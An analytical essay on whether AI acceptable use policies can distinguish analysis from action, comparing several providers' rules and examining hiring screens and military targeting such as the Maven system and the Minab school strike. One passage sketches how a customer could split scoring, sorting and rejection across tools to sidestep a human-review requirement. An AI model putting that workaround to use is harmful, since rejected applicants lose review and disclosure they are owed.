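# Can acceptable use policies rest on classifying AI tasks as analysis or action?

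## What the line between analysis and action is meant to do

Many of the rules that companies supplying AI models set for their customers allow analysis and restrict action. A customer may use a model to summarise, translate, identify or forecast, but may use it to decide, target, strike or deny only under certain conditions, or not at all. Describing a situation and acting on the description are usually different people's jobs, so the division seems natural, but it is harder to apply when the two jobs are steps in one process.

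A model might condense a week of intercepted phone calls into a one-page summary. An officer reads it and adds a name to a list of suspects, and soldiers use the list to arrest that person. It is unclear which of these steps a rule about analysis and action governs. The summary is only analysis, and the model took no part in the arrest. The rule may not cover the step in between, when the officer added the name to the list.

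The Israeli army has worked in roughly this way in the occupied West Bank, according to intelligence sources in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Unit 8200, a cyber warfare unit within military intelligence, uses small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords. Commanders who don't know Arabic can read the results directly, and they pick people to arrest from lists that keep growing. One source said that sometimes a division commander "wants 100 arrests per month". The sources worried less about accuracy than about faster reading leading to more arrests, since a vague suspicion is often enough for detention without trial. The army's spokesperson responded that professionals lead "a rigorous process" around any such tool.

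Commercial models have ended up in similar chains. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported for the Associated Press that the Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and used them heavily, along with transcription and translation tools. Its officers could then cross-check the translated material against the military's own targeting systems. OpenAI's policies prohibited customers from using its products to harm people, and translating a phone call harms nobody by itself. But one intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military replied, in a longer account published in the Irish Examiner as *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call that helps to identify a target.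 A rule that allows translation and forbids harm doesn't settle whether those translations counted as analysis or action.

### What an acceptable use policy is

An acceptable use policy, which some companies call a usage policy, is an AI provider's set of rules for what people may and may not do with its models. The provider is the company that makes the model available, not the customer who uses it or builds on it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions.

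A list of restrictions is legally binding only when the developer writes it into the terms of service for an account or the copyright licence that comes with a downloadable model. A model card, the fact sheet on which a developer lists the uses it considers out of scope, is not legally binding. Klyman also distinguishes acceptable use policies, which apply to the user's behaviour, from the policies developers use to shape what a model will answer. A model may therefore answer a harmless-looking request whose purpose breaks the acceptable use policy, or refuse a request whose purpose is allowed.

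Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies broadly, to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people using its apps, businesses building on its models, customers who use those models through a cloud company, and the end users of whatever those businesses build. It does not cover a commander who only reads a translated transcript on paper, because the commander has submitted nothing. Policies prohibit purposes as well as tasks, so the provider can still object to the analyst who made the transcript, but it would first have to know the purpose.

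If a provider suspects a breach, it can warn the user, slow or limit their access, suspend them or close the account. These measures affect only future access, so they cannot recall a translation that someone has already read. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it on their own machines, have even fewer options. Klyman found that 12 of the 30 developers release their main models this way, that they have few ways to see what users do, and that it is unclear whether copyright covers models.

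### Three tiers of use

What a customer does with a model falls into one of three tiers.

- The analytical tier covers uses that describe what is or was the case. Summarising the minutes of a meeting belongs here, and so does naming the bird in a photograph.
- The predictive tier covers uses that estimate something unknown or future, such as how many umbrellas a shop will sell next week, or how likely a borrower is to repay a loan.
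- The operational tier covers uses that select, order or carry out an act with effects in the world. Turning down the loan application is one. Booking and paying for a flight is another.

Most policies draw much the same distinctions without using these names. Klyman observes that a user may generally ask a model to classify how toxic a passage is, but not to write a toxic passage. When Anthropic announced an earlier revision of its policy, it referred to "back-office and analytical use cases" that it already permitted.

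Tiers apply to uses rather than models, since one model can summarise a loan file, estimate the chance of default and send the refusal letter, all within a minute. The West Bank case involved translation, but a source also told +972 Magazine that the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids.

The wording of an output also doesn't determine its tier. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional walk-through of an attack, based on technology that militaries already use. In it, algorithms scan satellite images and flag twelve sites of "unusual activity", which from then on are also the military's potential targets. The same flag on the same image therefore both describes a place and begins a choice about it.

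### The distinction in human factors research

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, drew a version of this distinction long before companies wrote usage policies for chatbots. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. In a system that keeps aircraft apart, these could be detecting another plane by radar, projecting the two flight paths, choosing to climb and moving the controls. A designer might fully automate the detection and projection, have the computer propose the climb, and leave the controls to the pilot.

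Each function can be automated to a different degree, and the degree matters as much as the function. The usual scale for decisions has ten levels. At the lowest, the person gets no help. At the next few levels, the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. Above those, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, or unless the person objects within a set time. At the highest, it decides and acts without regard to the person. The model is meant to help designers choose a level for each function by weighing how well people perform alongside the machine, how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

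Policy writers who sort tasks into analysis and action keep the 2000 model's functions but mostly drop its degrees of automation. "Recommendation" can mean a full menu of options or a single suggestion with ten seconds to object, and a rule that restricts only "decisions" treats the two alike. Policy writers also group the functions differently. The model counts projecting a trend as analysing information, so the analytical and predictive tiers both fall under one function. There is a decent reason to split them in a policy, since a score for what a person will probably do can prompt a decision about that person in a way that a translation usually doesn't. The operational tier combines two of the model's functions, choosing an action and performing it.

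Parasuraman and colleagues saw risks in automating the early functions too. They warn that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, so automating the analysis also alters the job of whoever decides. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told the Irish Examiner that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that with AI systems the military approves hundreds a week. Some of those systems suggest targets outright, so faster analysis can't explain the whole change. People still approve the strikes, but it is hard to believe that they are doing the same work as before.

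### Why policy writers like the line

A provider can usually see a customer's request but little about the customer's purpose, who will read the output or what will result from it. The task type is often clear from the request itself, as in "Translate this letter into Hebrew." A reviewer or an automatic filter can therefore apply a rule about task type as soon as the request arrives. Such a rule also lets a customer's lawyers tell staff in advance what they may do, which would be harder under a rule about consequences.

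The line also leaves most useful work unrestricted. Hospitals, courts, newspapers and armies all need to translate documents and summarise reports, and almost any of those documents could contribute to a decision that hurts somebody. A rule that stopped every such analysis would stop nearly all of this work. Klyman warns that scrupulous enforcement of acceptable use policies can already limit beneficial uses. Such a rule could sacrifice benefits even in war, the hardest setting. The Israeli military says that its AI tools have made intelligence more accurate and have many times helped to minimise civilian casualties. If that is even partly true, it is a reason not to ban translation outright.

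The line is also meant to keep responsibility with a person. If a model only informs, a person makes the choice, and a court or an employer knows whom to hold to account. Under Anthropic's policy, in areas such as credit, housing and medical advice, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it, and that person stays responsible for the result. Internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation need no such review. Klyman is more critical, describing acceptable use policies as shifting responsibility and liability from the developer to users, who are sometimes badly placed to carry them. Both accounts can be true, because keeping a person in charge also keeps blame away from the provider. It protects the people affected only if the person in charge can and does examine the model's output.

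### Three tests

These reasons hold even if the line is imperfect, as long as it gives the right answer often enough. That depends on whether people classify the same task the same way, whether the label stays accurate after someone passes the output on, and whether the label corresponds to the harm.

Readers need to agree on how to classify a task because a rule that careful readers apply differently gives customers no guidance and the provider no fair ground for suspending anyone. Almost everyone would classify translating a rental contract as analysis, but readers disagree about ranking forty job applicants. One sees a description of forty CVs, another a forecast of who would do well in the job, and a third a selection, because the manager will only interview the top five. Anthropic avoids the dispute by putting screening, ranking and rejecting candidates under a single heading with the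 same requirements.

A label can also be correct when a task is done and stop fitting once people act on the result. The label for translating film subtitles doesn't change, because viewers only read the translation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes a case where the use did change. During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for nuclear weapons, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Officials then worked out that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the material on board, and called the operation off, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account rests on four anonymous sources. If it is right, the chatbot's task was identification, which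 is clearly analysis, but within a few steps its answer had become the grounds for preparing to board a foreign ship. The label would have stopped fitting just as quickly if the chatbot had identified the cargo correctly.

The remaining purpose is to prevent harm. A rule that lets a model summarise a diabetic patient's records but not adjust the insulin pump correctly treats the action as more dangerous. A bad summary may mislead a doctor, who has some chance of noticing, while a wrong dose goes straight into the patient. But analysis can also be more dangerous than action, and Anthropic's own rules include both a prohibited analysis and a permitted action. The company prohibits tracking people without their consent, even when the tracking consists only of analysing data that was already collected. Where the law permits, it lets a customer pay an insurance claim on a model's recommendation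 with no human review, although paying a claim is an action. In both cases the drafters seem to have considered who stood to lose, and their decisions did not follow the line between analysis and action.

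## How AI companies word the line

Anthropic's current Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It bans some uses of the company's model, Claude, for everyone and attaches conditions to others, which it calls high-risk. Both lists include analytical and predictive uses, and no sentence in the policy simply permits analysis and restricts action. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, still advises German product teams to take the wording seriously, because a customer or their own legal department can now cite it against them.

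### The conditions on high-risk recommendations

The conditions apply to what Anthropic calls a "High-risk AI Recommendation", which is a recommendation in one of eleven areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Within each area, the rule covers only the outputs Anthropic lists. For housing, these are approving, denying or ranking an application to rent or buy, ending a tenancy, and starting an eviction or foreclosure. The conditions therefore don't apply when a landlord asks Claude to translate a lease.

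Several of the listed outputs belong to the analytical or predictive tier. The medical list includes interpreting a patient's test results to reach a diagnosis, and the credit list includes credit scores that a lender uses to approve, refuse or price a loan. Anthropic evidently thought a score could do harm even if it only informs the lender.

Anyone who uses such a recommendation must have a qualified person "meaningfully review" it before it is given as advice or used to implement a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The user must also tell the affected person clearly that AI helped produce the recommendation, but doesn't have to name Claude.

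The exclusions narrow the rule considerably. They cover internal summaries and analysis that are "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered", as well as general information, such as an explanation of how a law works, if Claude doesn't apply it to somebody's circumstances. They also cover carrying out a decision a person has already made, or applying a fixed formula that leaves the model no judgement about the individual.

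Together, these exclusions can reverse the usual order, so that Anthropic restricts an action less than the assessment that led to it. For example, once a caseworker has decided to end someone's benefit, Claude can stop the payments and send the letter with no further review. The rule is about judging an individual, and such a judgement can fall in any of the three tiers.

The waiver of review covers four decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the person concerned: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Paying half the claim doesn't qualify. The list omits loans, flats and jobs, perhaps because a loan can hurt the borrower, and giving a flat or a job to one applicant denies it to the others.

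Anthropic comes closest to a plain division between analysis and action in its rules on using Claude to control hardware. Monitoring a machine and reporting on it needs no special controls, and neither does writing commands that a qualified person reviews before the machine runs them. The controls apply when equipment that could injure someone acts on Claude's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, the equipment must go into a safe state if the connection drops, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as speed, force or dose. The line works better here than in hiring or lending because people can usually tell when a robot arm has started to move.

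### The analysis that Anthropic bans

Anthropic doesn't accept human review as a safeguard in policing. Its policy bans using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" in law enforcement or criminal justice, with examples ranging from opening an investigation to granting early release. A detective therefore can't ask Claude for a recommendation, even though a loan officer can ask for one and then review it. Without the word "suggest", a police force could call its software a decision-support system and argue that the officer who signs the form makes the decision. Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned only "determinations" in criminal justice, though it also banned any other official law enforcement use that wasn't on a short list of exceptions.

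Those exceptions came close to the line between analysis and action. Police could use Claude for back-office work, including document summarisation, and for analysing data to find missing persons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had reworded the exceptions because they sometimes made it hard to tell which uses it permitted, and said the rewording didn't change what it allowed. The current text has an exception for "legal research and analysis" by police and courts but none for missing persons, and it prohibits monitoring in law enforcement investigations. In 2024 the policy clearly allowed an officer to use Claude to search the phone records of a missing teenager, who can't consent to being tracked. An officer who wants to do this now has to argue from the company's announcement that it is still allowed.

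The ban on tracking people without their consent applies well beyond the police. It covers their location, biometrics, movements, online activity, communications and associations. It also covers stored data, so Cornelißen reads it as requiring consent or another sound legal basis for a feature that analyses named employees' messages. But Anthropic also lists evaluating a worker's performance or behaviour among the high-risk recommendations it permits with review. A manager who has Claude grade one employee's customer chats could fall under either rule. Consent is probably the best way to decide which applies, because the ban exempts analysis that people have agreed to.

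The same ban lists "battlefield management" as an example of tracking a person, alongside facial recognition and predictive policing, but Anthropic doesn't define the term. Planning fuel deliveries for a brigade tracks no person, so it would be allowed if the ban covers only tracking people, even though the phrase "battlefield management" taken alone would rule it out.

The weapons section instead depends on the purpose of the work. It prohibits developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Much of that work is ordinary programming. A routine that predicts where a moving object will be in two seconds could steer a wildlife camera or a gun, and the code might be identical, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from the task alone. Anthropic can also tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers.

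### Two hundred job applications

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for one job. It has Claude summarise them, score each out of 100, rank them and reject the bottom 150. The employment heading in Anthropic's policy covers "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates", so the company clearly has some duties, but it is less clear when they begin.

Summarising is the easiest step to classify. A half-page summary of a CV contains no recommendation, so the exclusion for internal summarisation fits it. The exclusion fits less well if the summaries end with remarks like "strong candidate". Another problem arises if the hiring manager reads only the summaries, because volunteer work left out of a summary is then never considered. That could be called screening, but it stretches the word, and most readers would probably allow plain summaries.

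Careful readers are most likely to disagree about scoring. The employment list doesn't mention scores, but the credit list does. The company's lawyer could argue that Anthropic deliberately left scores out of the employment list, so a score is internal analysis until somebody turns it into a shortlist. A stricter reader would answer that scoring 200 people against a job's requirements is screening. The stricter reading seems better, because anyone can turn the scores into a ranking by sorting the spreadsheet.

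Ranking is explicitly on the list, so by default the company needs a reviewer. But a recruiter who uses the ranking only to decide the order in which to read the files, and then reads all 200, could say that the ultimate recommendation was their own.

If the ranking does count, it is still unclear how much review it needs, because Anthropic requires the review to be meaningful but sets no amount. Someone who treats the ranked list as a single recommendation could scan it for ten minutes, swap two names and approve it. Someone who treats it as 200 recommendations would have to open the files, which at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours for the bottom 150 alone. How well people check such lists is an empirical question that policy wording can't settle.

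Rejecting candidates is also on the list, and none of the exceptions for favourable decisions applies. But if a manager has reviewed the ranking and decided whom to turn down, Claude can send all 150 emails, since that only carries out a decision already made. The case is harder if the manager decides, before seeing any names, to reject everyone outside the top 50. The manager has then set only the cutoff, and Claude's scores determine who is rejected. The exclusion for fixed rules shouldn't apply, because it requires the model to make no judgement about the individual.

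A company could try to avoid the rule by having Claude produce the scores, a spreadsheet sort them, and a mail program reject everyone below the cut. It could call the scoring internal analysis and point out that the other steps involve no model. Under that reading, the company could reject 150 people on a model's judgement without a qualified reviewer and without telling them that AI played a part. This is a bad reading of the policy, since the scores are in effect the recommendation the company acts on, but the text does not require customers to assess a chain of steps as a whole. Anthropic could close much of the gap by copying its credit wording into the employment list, so that the list covered any score used to screen, rank or reject a candidate.

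Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy drew the line elsewhere. In June 2024 Anthropic listed "resume screening" and "hiring tools" as high-risk and included any integration related to such decisions. The category depended on the field in which the AI was used, so it would have covered the summaries. Anthropic required professional review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affected people, and encouraged it for everything else. Companies had to disclose their use of AI to their "customers or end users", and a rejected applicant may be neither. In 2025 Anthropic announced that the high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. A vendor selling ranking software to employers could have argued that this exempted it. The current text requires disclosure to the subject of the decision, which serves applicants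 much better.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy. The 2026 version replaces seven broad categories with eleven named areas and drops automatically generated content for publication from the high-risk list. That fits a rule about judging individuals, because an automated news story usually decides nothing about its readers. Anthropic used to reserve the right to suspend customers if it learned of a violation, and now it needs only to suspect one. This increases the risk of suspension for a company whose scoring could fall on either side of the line.

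### OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A year earlier, according to a printed copy from November 2025, the same clause covered high-stakes "decisions". The new term covers decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps" if they have a material effect on someone's rights, safety, use of essential services or similar interests. The old wording might have missed an AI agent that files an asylum form, because the agent submits something without making a decision.

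OpenAI's rule therefore applies when a use affects a person in one of twelve sensitive areas, which include employment. For the 200 applications, the rule allows summaries without human review but requires review at some point before the rejections. Whether the scores need review depends on how the company uses them. If the recruiter sees only the top 50 applications, the ranking materially affects all the other applicants.

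OpenAI describes the human role in several ways. It requires "human review" in its policy, and in a reply to Amnesty International about national security, it wrote of "appropriate human review" (OpenAI, 2026). It asks for "human involvement" in its guidance for ChatGPT agent, and for "appropriate human judgment and accountability" in its principles for national security partnerships. Clicking a button is involvement but hardly judgement, so a customer who wanted to do the minimum could rely on the phrase "human involvement".

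Like Anthropic, OpenAI bans some kinds of analysis even if a person reviews the results. Nobody may use its services to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", or to evaluate people by their social behaviour. It also prohibits monitoring or profiling individuals' private information without their authorisation. An earlier version of the policy banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" without specifying who had to authorise it, and Gizmodo noted that this might not rule out legal monitoring.

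Google's much shorter *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits automated decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" only if they also lack human supervision and fall in a high-risk domain such as employment, healthcare or housing. A company that automatically rejects 150 applicants could argue that the ban doesn't apply because nobody has a right to a job interview. Supervision is also a looser requirement than review, since one person can supervise a system without looking at any particular case. Google separately bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent, which is an analytical use in many cases. It may make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

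The older version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* was broader. It listed automated decisions in areas affecting people's rights or well-being, but oddly put them under content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", although rejecting a tenant, for example, isn't normally misinformation. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of health models, has the same arrangement and makes no allowance for human supervision. Google stated in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. Read literally, though, the policy changed from banning automated decisions in these areas to banning harmful ones.

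Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publish model weights and attach their usage rules to a licence. Meta's 2025 policy for Llama 4 bans the whole field of military and warfare uses, but in employment, credit and housing it targets an effect, unlawful discrimination. DeepSeek's model licence of October 2023 also bans all military use, and it restricts fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create a binding obligation.

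| Provider | Trigger for decisions about people | Trigger for military or police use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A listed output, within a field | The task and its purpose, such as suggesting an arrest or building targeting software |
| OpenAI | The effect on the person, within a field | The customer's purpose, which OpenAI must approve |
| Google | The harmful effect of an automated decision, within a field | No specific clause |
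| Meta (Llama 4) | The effect, such as unlawful discrimination | The field |
| DeepSeek (2023 licence) | The legal effect of a fully automated decision | The field |

For downloadable models, a use policy's wording may matter less than whether the policy binds anyone. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy. Meta builds its policy into the Llama licence, and DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its own licence agreement. Alibaba also has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. Neither the licence nor the model cards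 mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence leaves no legal room for use restrictions.

### How the military wording changed

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on military use from its policy. OpenAI's changelog describes that month's edit only as making the policies clearer and giving "more service-specific guidance". The ban had covered the whole military field, so it applied both to translating a menu for an army canteen and to choosing a bombing target. After the removal, the policy relied on narrower rules against harm and weapons to distinguish them.

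Anthropic used the line between analysis and action more directly in June 2024, when it announced contractual exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity. It kept its bans on weapons design and use, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. A warning is a prediction under the definitions used here. Anthropic hoped that such a warning would open "a window for diplomacy", but it could give a government time to strike first. The exception controls which agency receives the analysis and for what broad purpose, but it can't control what the agency does with a correct warning.

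In February 2025, Google dropped from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Those principles cover what Google itself builds and sells. Its policy for users, last modified in December 2024, has general rules against violence and illegal activity but no clause on weapons or the military.

OpenAI has since brought back a broad restriction in another form. Under the November 2026 text, nobody may use its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes without the company's "review and approval". Approved customers must still preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. Even an intelligence unit that only wants phone calls translated now needs permission.

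## Applying the line to a military targeting workflow

A common version of the military targeting cycle has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means identifying a person, vehicle or building of interest. Fixing means establishing where it is at a particular time, and tracking means following it from there. At the "target" step, staff decide whether to strike it and with what. Engaging means carrying out the strike, and assessing means checking the result. A policy that allows analysis and restricts action has to draw a line somewhere in this cycle. The natural place is after tracking, but the US military's main targeting software now covers steps on both sides of that line.

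### How Maven grew from image analysis to strike planning

That software is the Maven Smart System. It descends from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the first software searched the footage for possible militant hideouts. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over.

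The system has since expanded to cover the whole targeting cycle. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. By 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models mark a possible target in live video with a yellow box. In the same program, the user can select the box, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

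In 2017 a company that supplied the image software could truthfully say that its product only analysed pictures, because the strike order went through someone else's system. The gaps between systems were inconvenient for the military, but they gave policy writers a place to put a rule. A supplier to Maven now contributes to a product that covers all three tiers. Merging the systems also saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

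Claude was added to the system after Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2024. Accounts of what it does differ. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* instead describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other models and doesn't directly recommend targets. A longer version of the same analysis, Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, calls its own picture of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative". A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action.

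Claude would fall into different tiers under these accounts. Ranking targets is at least predictive, and proposing a course of action is close to operational. An interface that turns typed questions into database searches returns a strike list if an officer asks for the ten most important radar stations still standing, even though the task sounds like analysis.

### What the software produces at each step

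The problem is easier to locate if we go through the cycle one step at a time. The outputs below are typical of a system like Maven.

| Step | What the software produces | Tier | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A label on an object, such as "launcher" | Analytical | An analyst chooses which objects to locate precisely |
| Fix | A position and a time | Analytical | Drones or satellites follow the object from there |
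| Track | A path, and an estimate of where the object will go | Analytical, then predictive | Staff work out how long they have to strike |
| Target | A priority, a ranking of available weapons and a proposed plan | Predictive, then operational | A commander approves, changes or rejects the plan |
| Engage | An order to a unit, or steering commands inside a weapon | Operational | The weapon hits or misses |
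| Assess | An estimate of the damage | Analytical | Staff decide whether to strike again |

The early steps fit their labels fairly well. Most people would agree that naming a vehicle in a photograph is description, even if they knew the photograph came from a military drone. The difficulty is that the next person has little use for the output except to continue the cycle.

Damage assessment is harder to classify because it looks harmless but can lead to another strike. After a strike, a model might compare two pictures of a building and report that half the roof is gone. Klare writes that Maven can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. A rule that allowed damage assessment as analysis would therefore also allow the first step of the next strike.

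Planned air campaigns also pass through several offices. Defense One sets out the process, following The Economist's Shashank Joshi:

1. A commander asks for options in a particular scenario.
2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with munitions.
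4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. The plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations directorate turns the plan into air tasking orders, which assign strikes to units up to two days ahead.

The database is mostly analysis and contains no orders. The weaponeer's software estimates blast effects and likely civilian harm, so it belongs in the predictive tier. War plans and tasking orders are operational.

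Legal advice is harder to classify. The Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether strikes are legal, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). A finding that a strike would be lawful is analysis in form, but it also removes an obstacle for a commander who already wants to hit the target.

Each office also builds on what the previous one hands over. A weaponeer's job is to work out which bomb would destroy a building, not to recheck what the building is. When people did all of this by hand, the process was slow enough that somebody might notice a mistake. Maven compresses several of the stages, which leaves people less time to notice one.

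### Where a target list stops being analysis

Suppose the software produces a spreadsheet of 600 sites. Each row has coordinates, a type of facility, the date of the latest image and a priority from 1 to 600. The air force can strike 200 sites tomorrow.

The first three columns describe the world and would mean the same thing to someone with no plan to attack anything. A civil aviation authority, for example, might want the coordinates of every radar station in a province. But a site has a priority only in relation to a purpose, which here is destroying it. The priority column therefore takes the list out of the analytical tier, as would a column for the recommended munition or the time to strike.

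A priority is only a ranking, which puts it in the predictive tier. It becomes operational when someone decides to strike the top 200 sites. If the officer who sets that number doesn't look at the entries, the software's ranking in effect determines which sites are hit. If the air force could strike all 600 tomorrow, the ranking would determine only the order, and the process that put sites on the list would determine the targets.

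Even a list of "candidate targets" with no priorities reflects an earlier choice, because somebody or something has already left out the sites not worth attacking. That choice is easy to miss because the list looks like an inventory. One could therefore argue that the list stopped being analysis before any priorities were added. That seems right if the software chose which sites to leave out, but too strict if an officer asked for every radar station and the software listed them all.

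So a policy writer can draw a workable line here by asking whether each output would make sense to someone with no intention of attacking. This test allows coordinates but excludes strike priorities. However, customers can get around it by adding the priorities in other software, as easily as an employer can with job applications. A label that passes the test can also be wrong, as apparently happened in the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war against Iran.

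### The campaign against Iran

The US air and missile campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. On 8 April the White House said that the campaign had struck more than 13,000 targets in its first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike the 13,000 targets (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, another senior official, James Mazol, said that the number of Maven users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react.

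The figure of 1,000 targets on the first day is less clear, because writers use it for different things. CSIS says the military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000. If both are exactly right, people rejected hardly any of the suggestions. More likely, both reports draw on the same number, which has been retold several times. Over the 38 days, the average was about 340 strikes a day, a third of the opening rate.

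Claude's part in the campaign is known mainly from press reports, many of which rely on unnamed sources. The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), spoke to more than a dozen anonymous sources in the United States and Israel. The White House maintained that all the targets of the strikes were legitimate military ones, but The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

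### The Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), citing two officials familiar with a military inquiry, reported a preliminary finding that the United States had carried out the strike.

The government has not formally accepted this. When asked in June, President Trump said "I don't think it was us" and added that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story. Investigators had given their findings to Central Command in April, but an official told KEYT that the failures went back years and needed further examination. The Pentagon still hadn't published the findings in late September.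 By then Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

Press accounts agree fairly well on the cause. The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. The American target database still listed it as a military facility. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the database, so the note never reached commanders. That account comes from the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Commanders could also have ordered an optional, separate check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did. Three sources told CNN that senior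 officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Whether AI contributed is still in dispute. Klare calls its role unclear, though he also describes a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it a human error but adds that AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in tracking the target, modelling it or choosing a weapon for it. Defense One argues that targets were selected faster than people could check them. That is plausible, but the database had been wrong for about a decade, and a slow campaign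 could have relied on it too.

Minab is therefore weak evidence about AI but good evidence about the line between analysis and action. The label "naval facility" was analysis. It was correct when somebody first entered it, but the use of the building changed and nobody removed the label before it became the basis for a strike. The 2019 note was also analysis, and it was right. Policies usually don't restrict analysis, yet whether the school was struck depended on which of the two reached the commander.

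### How well models find and fix

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published in September 2026, tests how well current models perform the first steps, "find" and "fix". It describes these steps as the core of an intelligence targeter's job, and argues that many people have stayed safe from targeting more because analysts' time was expensive than because their information was secret.

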